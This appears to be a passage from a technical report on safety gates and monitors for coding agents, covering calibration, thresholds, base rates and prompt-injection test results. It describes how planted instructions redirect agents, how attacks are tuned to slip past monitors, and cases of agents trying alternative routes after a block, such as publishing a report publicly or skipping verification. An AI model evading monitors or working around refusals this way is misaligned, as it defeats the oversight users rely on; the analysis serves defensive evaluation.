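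A rule could also compare the targets an action affects with a stated scope. Yang and colleagues' scope statements, applied mechanically, matched the benchmark's key for all 389 combinations of request and target that came up. The agreement is partly circular, because the researchers derived the statements from the key.

Other effects are harder to turn into a rule. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the user asked for a database migration, and the tool also deleted three tables. CAPER's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model inferred that data had been lost. A rule against shrinking databases would stop harmless compaction and miss many deletions, because databases like this one usually keep the freed space in the file until a separate command removes it. This tool happened to run that command. A better rule would count the tables and rows before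 and after, but somebody would have to write it for each kind of database.

A gate also has to receive an action to recognise it as harmful. CAPER runs only shell commands and leaves file edits to the harness, so the edits to `objects.json` in AmPermBench would have bypassed it too.

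## Calibration, thresholds and rare harms

Observed effects reduce a gate's uncertainty but rarely remove it. A model might still estimate a 20% chance that the user wanted to keep a shared branch, and the gate must allow or block its deletion. The right choice depends on how much harm each error would do and whether the model's estimates are well calibrated.

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 actions that it gives a 20% chance of harm, about 20 should turn out to be harmful. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a model that gives every action a 0.1% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which actions to block. Conversely, a model could rank every harmful action above every harmless one but give them all probabilities between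 90% and 95%, so a gate that blocked at 50% would block everything.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a needless block costs B and a harmful action that runs costs L. If the probability of harm is p, blocking costs (1 − p)B on average, because it is a mistake only when the action is harmless. Allowing the action costs pL on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)B < pL, which is the same as p > B / (B + L).

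If L = 10B, the gate should block actions whose probability of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. If L = 1,000B, it should block those above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If a needless block wastes one minute, L is ten minutes of repair work in the first case and about 17 hours in the second.

The formula can be used to work out how harmful a miss must be, relative to a needless block, for a given threshold to be right. Beno's gate flagged an action when a rule's score reached 0.5, which is right for calibrated scores only if a miss does no more harm than a needless block. The three-line gate for branch deletions allowed a deletion once the model put the probability that the user had asked for it at 90%. That threshold is right if a wrong deletion is nine times as bad as a needless block, but losing a colleague's unmerged work is probably worse than that.

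At a threshold of 0.1%, the model has to distinguish a risk of one in 2,000 from a risk of one in 500, and a team would struggle even to check whether it can. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, give the smallest sample of allowed actions that can show, with 90% confidence, that at most a share α of the actions a gate allows are harmful. If the sample contains no harmful actions, that size is log(0.1) / log(1 − α), rounded up, which is 25 for a limit of 1/11 and 2,302 for a limit of 0.1%. If it contains one harmful action, the 0.1% limit requires a sample of about 3,900.

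The case for a hard deny is strongest for actions like deleting a production database. If a team believes that more than one in 1,000 proposals to do so would be harmful, banning them all has a lower expected loss than allowing them all. A model could improve on the ban only by picking out deletions with a risk below 0.1%, and probabilities that low are the hardest to check. The case is weaker for deleting branches, which users often request and which usually does less damage.

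### When harmful actions are rare

Most published results give error rates for a whole gate instead of a probability for each action. The practical meaning of those rates depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, auto mode had a false positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 83%. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the gate would catch about 8 of them. It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only about one in six of its blocks would be correct.

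The true base rate is unknown, and the result changes a great deal with it:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Caught | Needlessly blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

A gate can be worth using even if only a low share of its blocks are right. By the same reasoning as before, its blocks prevent more loss than they cause if that share exceeds B / (B + L). When L = 10B, the gate in the top row causes more loss than it prevents, but the other two are worth using. When L = 1,000B, all three are worth using.

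Whether auto mode needs its second stage, which reviews whatever the first stage flags, also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless block. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the first stage alone would needlessly block about 850 actions and miss 0.7 harmful ones on average. Both stages together would needlessly block 40 and miss 1.7. The second stage therefore avoids about 780 needless blocks for each extra miss. On these figures, a team that would accept 1,000 needless blocks to prevent one miss should switch the second stage off.

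Security teams faced this problem long before coding agents existed. Axelsson showed that small false alarm rates overwhelm analysts when attacks are as rare as they are in practice, a result cited in *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a study of web attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language model judged 367 tool calls and only one was part of an attack. The model blocked 6% of the legitimate calls, or about 22, and missed the attack. One attack can't establish a miss rate, but people reviewing such a gate's decisions would spend their time on false alarms.

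Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless work. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested prompt injection detectors on 47,611 examples. Every gate had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to a reviewer to miss no more than 1% of attacks.

### How false alarms add up over many rules

Suppose a gate checks every action against k rules. If each rule wrongly flags a share f of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, the share of harmless actions that at least one rule flags is

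1 − (1 − f)^k.

With 23 rules and f = 1%, this is 21%. Interrupting at most 5% of harmless actions would require a false positive rate of about 0.22% per rule. The formula also applies to long sessions. With a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, the chance of at least one needless block in 100 reviewed actions is 33%.

Beno measured both quantities for a gate with 23 rules, so it is possible to compare the formula with what happened.

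| Model and rule text | False positive rate per rule | Interruptions if errors were independent | Interruptions measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14, one-sentence rules | 2.49% | 44% | 30.6% |
| Jev 1.14, with examples | 0.83% | 17% | 4.8% |
| Liquid d1, with examples | 1.39% | 28% | 24.2% |
| Liquid d1-ultra, with examples | 0.23% | 5% | 6.0% |

The measured figure is usually lower because errors tend to occur together. If two rules each wrongly flag five of 100 harmless actions, the user faces ten interruptions when the flagged actions are all different, but only five when they are the same. Related rules probably share mistakes. For example, a dry run of a database deletion could trigger the rules on permanent deletion, destructive database statements and changes to production.

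Another part of the gap comes from how Beno calculated the rate per rule, which also counts rules that fired wrongly on harmful actions. If an agent force-pushes and the model also wrongly flags the rule on discarding local changes, the rate goes up but no harmless action is interrupted. Only about a quarter of the judgments behind the rate concern harmless actions. Liquid d1-ultra, however, interrupted slightly more harmless actions than the formula predicts, so a disproportionate share of its false alarms must have been on those actions.

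A designer can't work out the burden on users from the rate per rule. With the same rule text, Liquid d1's rate per rule was less than twice Jev's, but it interrupted five times as many harmless actions. Interruptions from fixed rules add up in the same way, though a team can replay old commands through a denylist and count the interruptions before switching it on.

### What 52 cases can establish

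The 83% recall in the base-rate example comes from 52 overeager actions, of which auto mode missed nine (17%). If the 52 were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 9% to 30%. The false positive rate comes from 10,000 actions, so its interval is narrower, from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Developers can collect harmless actions by the thousand, but a harmful one has to happen in a real session and somebody has to notice it. Anthropic would need about 600 overeager actions to estimate the miss rate to within three percentage points either way.

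The 6.6% miss rate published for the first stage does not match a whole number of misses in 52 cases, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The figures may be averages over several runs, which would reduce the effect of the model's inconsistency but would not add new situations. The argument for switching off the second stage depends on the difference between the two published miss rates, so it is weak too.

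The 52 harmful actions were not a random sample either, since Anthropic could include only those that somebody had noticed. Actions that people missed may also be harder for a monitor to catch, and the interval doesn't account for this.

A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a meaningful error rate. A gate that caught all 52 cases could still have a miss rate of up to 5.6%, at 95% confidence. The same applies to false alarms. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that all but the smallest models correctly allowed all 150 harmless queries in a test of prompt-injection detection. Their false positive rate could still be as high as 2%, which would mean 200 needless blocks in 10,000 harmless actions.

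### Measured calibration in 2026

Several vendors promise that their decision models give calibrated probabilities. Researchers usually test this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps.

Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) generated the tasks in *TypedBench*, such as sorting support tickets and spotting phishing emails, from explicit rules, so that code could work out every correct answer. They tested Jev 1.13 and five versions of two open models, and none was calibrated across all the questions. Jev was underconfident on most of them, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. But it was overconfident when classifying the intent behind requests to a guardrail, the task in the benchmark most like a gate's. A team therefore can't use the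 same correction to a model's probabilities for every rule.

Jev's confidence also failed to reflect missing information. When the researchers removed a fact so that two answers fitted equally well, Jev still gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.89. A similar problem can arise at a gate when a user asks an agent to delete branches without saying which ones. If the monitor's confidence doesn't drop, the code can't use it to decide when to ask the user for clarification.

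Even a threshold derived correctly from the weights given to missed harms and false alarms can work badly if the model's probabilities are miscalibrated. In one test, Sharma and colleagues weighted a missed phishing email 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev flagged 498 of 500 emails, though only about half were phishing. It could tell phishing from legitimate emails well, but it gave nearly all the legitimate ones more than a 4.8% chance of being phishing.

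Calibration error varies widely between tasks and models. Messoudi and Mansar measured errors for Jev from 0.034 on one set of moderation prompts to 0.29 on a document-search task. On records of agent behaviour the error was only 0.076, but Jev was still a poor gate. With the threshold set for a risk of 15%, a third of the records it passed were unsafe, and it passed only 3% of the safe ones. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested decisions inside agent loops and found calibration errors from 2.6% to 26.6%, which differed between models much more than accuracy did. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, guard models trained to detect unsafe content, were among the best at classification but gave less reliable confidence estimates.

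Even a low calibration error is weak evidence that a model can catch rare harms. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a model that gives every action a zero chance of harm would catch none of them, but its calibration error would be only 0.1%, far better than any of the figures above.

*Evaluating System One models for agent security decisions* (Liu, 2026) tested Jev and three other decision models on detecting prompt injection, judging risky interactions and screening harmful requests. According to Kisielewicz and colleagues, Liu found that a model can have a low average calibration error and still confidently label some attacks safe. A gate that sends actions to a person only when the model's confidence is low would let those attacks through.

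Kisielewicz and colleagues looked for such confident misses by leaving one family of web attacks at a time out of a detector's training. One family was path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file path to reach files outside the permitted folder. Over ten training runs without this family, the ModernBERT detector gave 37% to 60% of path traversal requests less than a 5% chance of being attacks. When its training included the family, it sent nearly all of the same requests for review. Two decision models, Jev and Clef, did much better without any special training, sending at least 97.6% of every family for review while flagging no more than 5% of harmless traffic. But their developers haven't disclosed the training data, which may have contained these public attacks.

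A team can choose the threshold from its own labelled cases instead of relying on a model's probabilities. Messoudi and Mansar compared two ways of limiting the share of harmful items among those a gate allows. The first set the threshold equal to the limit, which would work for a calibrated model. It exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings where they could measure it, by as much as 73 percentage points. The second accepted a threshold only if it passed a statistical test on labelled cases, and it exceeded the limit in 7.8%. But often no threshold passed. With a limit of 5%, one passed in only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset, and a gate without one has to block everything. The second method also assumes that future actions resemble the labelled ones.

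### What happens when a reviewer knows the costs

A team could instead put the costs in the model's prompt and let it decide. In theory, the costs should change the model's decision but not its probability estimate, since the action and the evidence are the same. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities* with four language models that reviewed code changes. They used 720 patches, one that passed its tests and one that failed for each of 360 software issues.

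The reviewers estimated the probability that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. One version of the prompt treated both kinds of error as equally bad. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and stated the resulting threshold, a 9.1% probability of failure. The prompts were otherwise identical. The reported probabilities changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. Answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt, but for three of the four reviewers, changing the relative severity of the errors clearly had a larger effect than repetition.

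When bad patches carried a higher penalty, three of the reviewers on average lowered their estimates of the chance that a patch was bad, which made them more likely to accept a bad one. Mistral's model sometimes appeared to copy the threshold printed in the prompt. It reported exactly that number, 9.1%, as its probability in 37 of 80 cases where a second model had found no problem, and never did so when the prompt didn't contain it.

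Kudum and colleagues then applied the 9.1% threshold in code to both sets of probabilities. The table gives the average loss per issue, counting 10 for accepting a bad patch and 1 for rejecting a good one. Rejecting every patch would give an average loss of exactly 1.

| Reviewer | Its own decisions, told of the 10:1 costs | Coded threshold, same probabilities | Coded threshold, probabilities given under equal costs |
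|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Moving the decision into code helped a little, and keeping the 10:1 costs out of the prompt helped much more. This supports having a model score and code decide, provided that the model isn't told how the code will use its score. But the coded threshold did no better than rejecting every patch, and it accepted at most 2.25% of them. When the researchers also combined each reviewer's estimate with a second model's, the system accepted 58–68% of patches at equal costs and none at 10:1. The probabilities were too inaccurate for such a strict threshold.

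A gate on agent actions may have an easier task at that cost ratio. Half the patches were bad, so a reviewer needed strong evidence to put the risk of a patch below the 9.1% threshold. Most agent actions are harmless, so their estimated risk starts well below that threshold. At 1,000:1 this advantage disappears, because a base rate of one harmful action in 1,000 puts the average action's risk almost exactly at the threshold.

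Telling a monitor to be cautious may still work when it gives only a verdict, since auto mode's deliberately strict first stage misses fewer harmful actions than the full pipeline. But the second stage also reasons in writing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

### Calibrating a fixed rule

A fixed rule gives no probability, but a team can still calculate one from the recorded rate of harm among the actions the rule stops. Suppose a denylist entry for deleting branches on a server has stopped 400 commands, and a reviewer judges that 20 of them, or 5%, would have done harm. If L = 10B, that rate is below the 9% threshold and the rule loses more than it saves. If L = 1,000B, the rule is well worth keeping.

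The same records can show how to narrow the rule. For example, the user might have named the branch in 250 of the 400 cases, with one of those cases harmful (0.4%), compared with 19 of the other 150 (13%). At L = 10B, the team should then let the agent delete branches that the user has named and keep blocking the rest. This method is the same as Recht's table of past rates, except that it uses a person's judgment instead of the observed outcome. The team would also have to review a sample of the commands that the rule allowed, because the log of blocked commands doesn't include the harmful ones that the rule failed to block.

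Counting works less well for bans meant to prevent disasters. At L = 1,000B, a ban is worthwhile if more than 0.1% of the actions it stops are harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 blocked actions, none of them harmful. If its agents propose deleting the production database once a month, collecting that many would take 250 years.

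## Manipulation of the gate, and change over time

A rule or threshold chosen from past actions stays accurate only while new actions resemble the old ones. In the studies of formulas and experts, this resemblance could mostly be assumed, because the subjects seldom knew the formula or tried to defeat it. The men in Burgess's parole study didn't have his list of 21 factors, and a patient can't change the signs of a blood clot to satisfy the PERC rule.

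Someone who plants instructions in a file for a coding agent to read may know exactly how the agent's gate works, and an agent that is refused one action can propose another seconds later. Gates also become less effective even when no one is trying to get around them, as teams adopt new tools and companies replace the models behind their monitors.

### How people respond to a rule they know

The number of books in a household predicts how well its children do at school, but parents who knew that an admissions formula used this number could fill an attic with unread books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give this example in *Strategic Classification*. They model the problem as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and a "Contestant" can then change the facts about an applicant, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection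 −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2. The Jury wants its verdicts to fit the applicants as they were before any change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that children from homes with more than 50 books do well, that each extra book costs 0.05, and that admission to a school is worth 2 to a family. A family will then buy up to 39 books, because 40 would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school accepts every child with more than 50 books at home, any family that starts with at least 12 can get in. If the school requires 90 books instead, only families that started with more than 50 will reach that number. The school then accepts the right children, but deserving families with fewer than 90 books have to buy more. Similarly, a stricter threshold on a gate interrupts users with harmless requests more often.

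The Jury must know what a change costs to set the bar correctly. Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for costs like those in the example. For general costs, no efficient method can come close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

People trying to game a classifier lose much more by changing some facts than others. A spammer can remove a link to malicious software, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested a method that takes such losses into account on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. This allowed it to beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

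The same reasoning can rank the evidence available to a gate. An agent can change its explanation of an action with no effort, and the wording of a command with little. The effect is hard to change, because an agent that is trying to delete a branch has to delete it. This is a further argument for gates like CAPER, which judge what a command did in a trial run.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how much damage gaming does when real money is involved. They recruited 1,557 people in Kenya to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some had to work out which phone use would earn the payment. Others saw the formula in plain words and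 could move sliders to see how their payment would change (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix).

The researchers had first paid participants to change single behaviours, which showed how hard each was to change. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person ½cd², where c is larger for harder behaviours. If the rule pays β for each action, the person gains βd − ½cd², which is greatest when d = β/c. The table applies this to the formula for income, using figures in cents from an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

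| Behaviour | Cost c | Standard rule: payment per action | Predicted change per week | Adjusted rule: payment per action | Predicted change per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | 0.625 | +1.1 | 0.542 | +0.9 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −11.3 | −0.107 | −3.1 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. Both counts help predict income, but people can easily send fewer texts, so the standard rule becomes less accurate once they know how it works. The adjusted rule accounts for these responses in advance and gives the number of texts much less weight.

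Disclosing the standard rules increased their prediction error by 23%, averaged over several characteristics, compared with 9.3% for the adjusted rules. Both figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The formulas were also weak to begin with, since the one for income accounted for less than 2% of the variation between people.

Secrecy helped in the experiment. Participants who didn't know the income formula tended to guess wrong, sending more texts and making fewer calls. But Hardt and colleagues warn that a secret rule may leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from the decisions it produces. The gates on coding agents have little secrecy anyway. Auto-review's code is public, as Trębacz and colleagues note, and Claude Code prints its monitor's default rules on request. Both gates also explain their refusals to the agent. Sankar and colleagues found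 that such explanations help agents finish their tasks, and withholding them to hide the rule would remove that help.

A designer may also want adaptation. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that leads students to study. An agent that is refused permission to delete a branch and archives it instead has adapted usefully. If it looks for another way to delete the branch, it has adapted only to the gate's wording.

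### What each kind of gate is weak against

Security researchers had doubts about learned detectors long before coding agents existed. Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite extensive academic research. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to its training data than at finding something new. A modern language model is trained on far more data than those detectors were, so it may recognise many attacks that would have been new to them, but an attacker can also choose the text it is given as input.

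A learned monitor bases its decisions on text that can mislead it. Persuasive text has no effect on a fixed rule, but the rule misses harmful actions that take a form it doesn't name. An attacker who finds a form missing from a denylist can use it every time until someone adds an entry.

A gate that combines a model's scores with coded decisions has the monitor's weakness wherever a score can change the result. Beno included calls whose text tried to instruct the model, but doesn't claim to show how well the decision models resist deliberate manipulation. Planted text can't override a coded prohibition that doesn't depend on a score, but the prohibition covers only what its author described.

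### Withholding text from the monitor

Claude Code protects its monitor mainly by withholding the text most likely to mislead it: the agent's prose, tool outputs, and the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls. If a web page persuades the agent to send passwords to a stranger's server, the monitor sees the command to send them but not the page, and nothing in the user's messages supports that command.

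A separate detector scans files, web pages and other tool outputs before the agent receives them. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the detector adds a warning. To succeed, a planted instruction has to evade this detector, redirect the agent, and produce an action that the monitor classifies as safe and consistent with the user's request. Anthropic argues that getting past both layers is much harder than getting past either alone. The monitor probably offers less protection when the user's request is vague, because more actions fit a vague request.

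When an agent hands part of a task to a subagent, the subagent's monitor treats the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so the work appears fully authorised. Claude Code therefore has its monitor review the task at the handover, where it can block the task. Once the subagent finishes, the monitor reviews everything the subagent did, in case something the subagent read redirected it. At that stage the monitor can only add a warning to the results.

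The disadvantage is that, along with manipulative text, the monitor loses facts such as who owns the job that a command would cancel. A designer can recover some of these facts by having ordinary code look them up. Before a `git push`, Claude Code now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted and gives the result to the monitor, according to Anthropic. A field with three possible values gives an attacker far less room to manipulate the monitor than a page of text does. Before a branch deletion, code could similarly report, as a yes or no, whether the agent created `fix/cart-total` and whether the branch contains unmerged work. However, somebody has to predict which facts the monitor will need, just as the author of a fixed rule has to predict which actions to name.

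### The July 2026 injection tests

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well coding agents resist prompt injection. The test had 72 scenarios, which Trajectory Labs withheld from Anthropic and ran ten times each. It used the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of 17 July 2026. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic published these success rates:

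| Agent and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without a gate. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 runs, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is good evidence that these models resist this kind of attack, but it provides very little evidence of how much the gate adds.

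The Codex results are more informative about a gate. Successful attacks fell from 137 of 720 runs under Full Access to 42 under Auto-review. But Full Access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the reviewing model may account for only part of the drop.

A result of zero also leaves room for some successful attacks. Suppose a share r of similar scenarios would let the attack through. The chance of finding none among 72 is (1 − r)^72. This chance is 5% when

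r = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 0.041.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. Treating all 720 runs as independent would lower that limit to 0.4%, but ten runs of one scenario mostly repeat the same test. The 5.83% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is also less precise than it looks, because its 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios.

The attacks were also fixed in advance. Their designers optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not in the results, and did not adapt them to either gate. Someone attacking a particular product could study its gate and revise the attack. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figure for Codex may already be out of date.

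### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI had tested Auto-review on synthetic prompt injections before releasing it in April. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate was 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer allowed most of the remaining cases because it rated them as not serious enough to refuse, and researchers often agreed. The difference therefore partly reflects how the test defined harm.

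The 99.3% figure can't be applied directly to the July results. If the reviewer had stopped 99.3% of the attacks that worked under Full Access, about 0.1% of attacks would have succeeded, but 5.83% did. Some of the harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer, which examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox. The attacks may also have differed from OpenAI's synthetic ones, and the two tests took place months apart.

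The reviewer's recall was 96.1% on the hard version of another test, MonitoringBench. This test counts a run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it. That is a looser standard than stopping each harmful action, because the refusal might come after some of the damage.

Trębacz and colleagues tell users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security. They are fixing the weaknesses that testers found, but don't expect such systems "to become a source of deterministic guarantees". Even high recall on a fixed set of attacks doesn't guarantee security, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one attack to work.

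### Apollo Research's test

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that auto mode had missed and advice on strengthening auto mode. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work.

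Apollo tested the new version of the monitor on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Suppose the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. If the new version catches half of those but misses 2% of the other 880, it misses 60 old cases and about 18 new ones, or 78 in total. It adds about three new misses for every ten it fixes. Anthropic reasonably concludes that the improvement extends beyond the attacks it had studied, but it doesn't report whether the new version also blocks more harmless actions.

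The 7% applies only to these attacks, which Apollo designed to find the monitor's weaknesses, so it isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. It also doesn't show how well the monitor would do against someone who adapted to the new version. Björkegren and colleagues criticise the usual practice of retraining a system after each round of gaming, because each new version responds to what people did last time and the process may never settle.

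### Agents that try again after a refusal

An agent may try another route simply because its first attempt failed, even without an attacker or any intent to deceive. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. In another case, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. Anthropic says auto mode would block this.

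Dhuri recorded the same persistence with a fixed gate. Seven of the 11 forbidden requests that the gate blocked came from a single run. Each refusal message identified the gate as its source, so the agent could tell that a rule was in force. After the seventh refusal, the agent reported that the action required confirmation. All five runs with blocked requests used the same agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, so the other agents in the test may be less persistent.

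Repeated attempts are a particular problem for a monitor that can give different answers to similar actions. If it misses 17% of harmful actions and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through would be

1 − 0.83³ = 43%.

The real figure is probably much lower, because a monitor that detects a deletion once will usually detect it again. A fixed rule gives the same result however often the agent repeats a command, but it can miss a different form of the same action. Neither kind of gate helps if the agent uses a route the gate doesn't check, such as an edit inside the project.

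Designers use a simple counter, which is a fixed rule, to limit how many attempts an agent gets. When Claude Code reaches its limit on blocked actions, it asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Codex also stops after repeated refusals, and OpenAI watches for agents that try to manipulate the reviewer. These limits must leave agents room to adapt, since Codex often finds a safer way to continue after a refusal.

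Yu and colleagues argue that a gate should treat even an innocent retry as a new request for permission. In one of their airline tests, a booking failed because the agent had entered data in the wrong format. The agent tried again without telling the customer, and the gate blocked it because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a person, citing the rule. The block seems excessive for a formatting error, but after several silent retries an agent may be attempting something quite different from what the customer approved.

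### Models and rules that age

A learned monitor can change even when the team using it changes nothing, as two hosted models in Beno's study did within two weeks. A company can change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. The larger of the two shifts was 3.8 points. If a gate with 97% recall lost that much, it would miss 68 of every 1,000 harmful actions instead of 30. The drop would be easy to overlook on a small test set, since 3.8% of 52 actions is only two.

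A model's speed can also change. Perplexity's Decider v1.2 took a median of 2.4 seconds to answer in its first week and 0.5 seconds two weeks later. Beno's product allows three seconds, so some answers in the first week would have arrived too late. When a provider fails, Beno's gate asks the user, which is safe but adds interruptions unrelated to the action. Companies also withdraw models, as Perplexity did with the previous version of Decider during the study. Beno's product has a backup model for such cases, but its error rates are different, so the gate may decide differently during an outage.

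A fixed rule can stop covering the actions it was meant to block when the agents' work changes. Suppose a team's denylist blocks `git push` commands that delete shared branches. The team then connects its agents to its code-hosting site, and the connection includes a separate function for deleting branches. The denylist doesn't match this function, and nobody will notice until an agent uses it. An allowlist would block the new function from the start. Users also loosen even well-designed lists over time.

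Risk scores and tables of past rates also become outdated, as Recht warns, and a gate can make this harder to detect. In the earlier example, 60% of force-pushes to shared branches did harm, so the best policy was to block them all. If a new version of the agent reduced that rate to 5%, the table would still show 60%, because the gate would have blocked every force-push that could have revealed the improvement. To detect the change, the team would have to send some of the blocked actions to a person and record that person's judgment.

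### What it costs to repair a gate

The cost of a repair includes finding the error, correcting it, and checking that the correction hasn't caused others.

| Gate | Usual repair | What the repair can break |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist or denylist | Edit an entry | Decisions on other commands that match the entry |
| Sandbox | Permit a path or connection | Protection against anything else that can use it |
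| Risk score | Fit new weights to recent cases | Decisions on actions near the threshold |
| Learned monitor | Reword its instructions, supply more facts or retrain it | Decisions that seem unrelated |
| Model scores with coded decisions | Rewrite a rule's description or move its threshold | Decisions that depend on that score |

Fixed rules are usually the easiest to correct once someone finds the mistake. When the NOMOS compiler produced a rule that would have blocked customers from identifying themselves, it removed the two affected tools from the rule and logged the policy sentence and the reason, that each tool "satisfies the condition it would be blocked by". A reviewer can check a repair like this in a minute. Finding gaps takes more work, and that work grows with the number of tools. Sandboxes also need regular attention because someone has to configure each new capability, so Anthropic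 considers them safe but laborious to maintain.

A learned monitor can handle many new tools without a new rule, which saves some of this work. Correcting a specific mistake is harder, as Anthropic found when it tried rewording its monitor's instructions on consent. Giving the monitor more facts worked better in Apollo's test, but it also led to new misses. These could appear anywhere, so the team had to repeat the whole test to find them.

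Scoring each rule separately makes some corrections easier, since a team can add examples to a rule's description without retraining the model. But in Beno's study, the added examples raised the false positive rate of two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Clef Flash, so a team that switches models can't assume its old corrections will still work.

Repeating the test is cheap. All of Beno's main runs cost about $944 for 1.43 million requests, and running the full set of 2,643 calls through Jev 1.14 would cost a little over a dollar. The main expense is maintaining a set of labelled actions that covers the team's current tools and the mistakes its agents now make. A denylist needs such a set too, because replaying last year's commands won't show that the list has no entry for this year's tools.

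## What people do when a gate interrupts them, and who may overrule it

Even a well-maintained list of rules leaves some actions undecided. A strict gate made of fixed rules usually refers these to a person, as an allowlist does with every unfamiliar command, so its safety depends on the person's answer. If a gate refers 90% of harmful actions to the user and the user refuses half of those, it prevents 45% of all harmful actions. Its recall would still be 90% if every referral counted as a stopped action.

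### How carefully people read prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic infers that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

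Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. The sample was not representative and people may misreport their habits, but the results give little reason to expect that warning users about incidents will make them read prompts.

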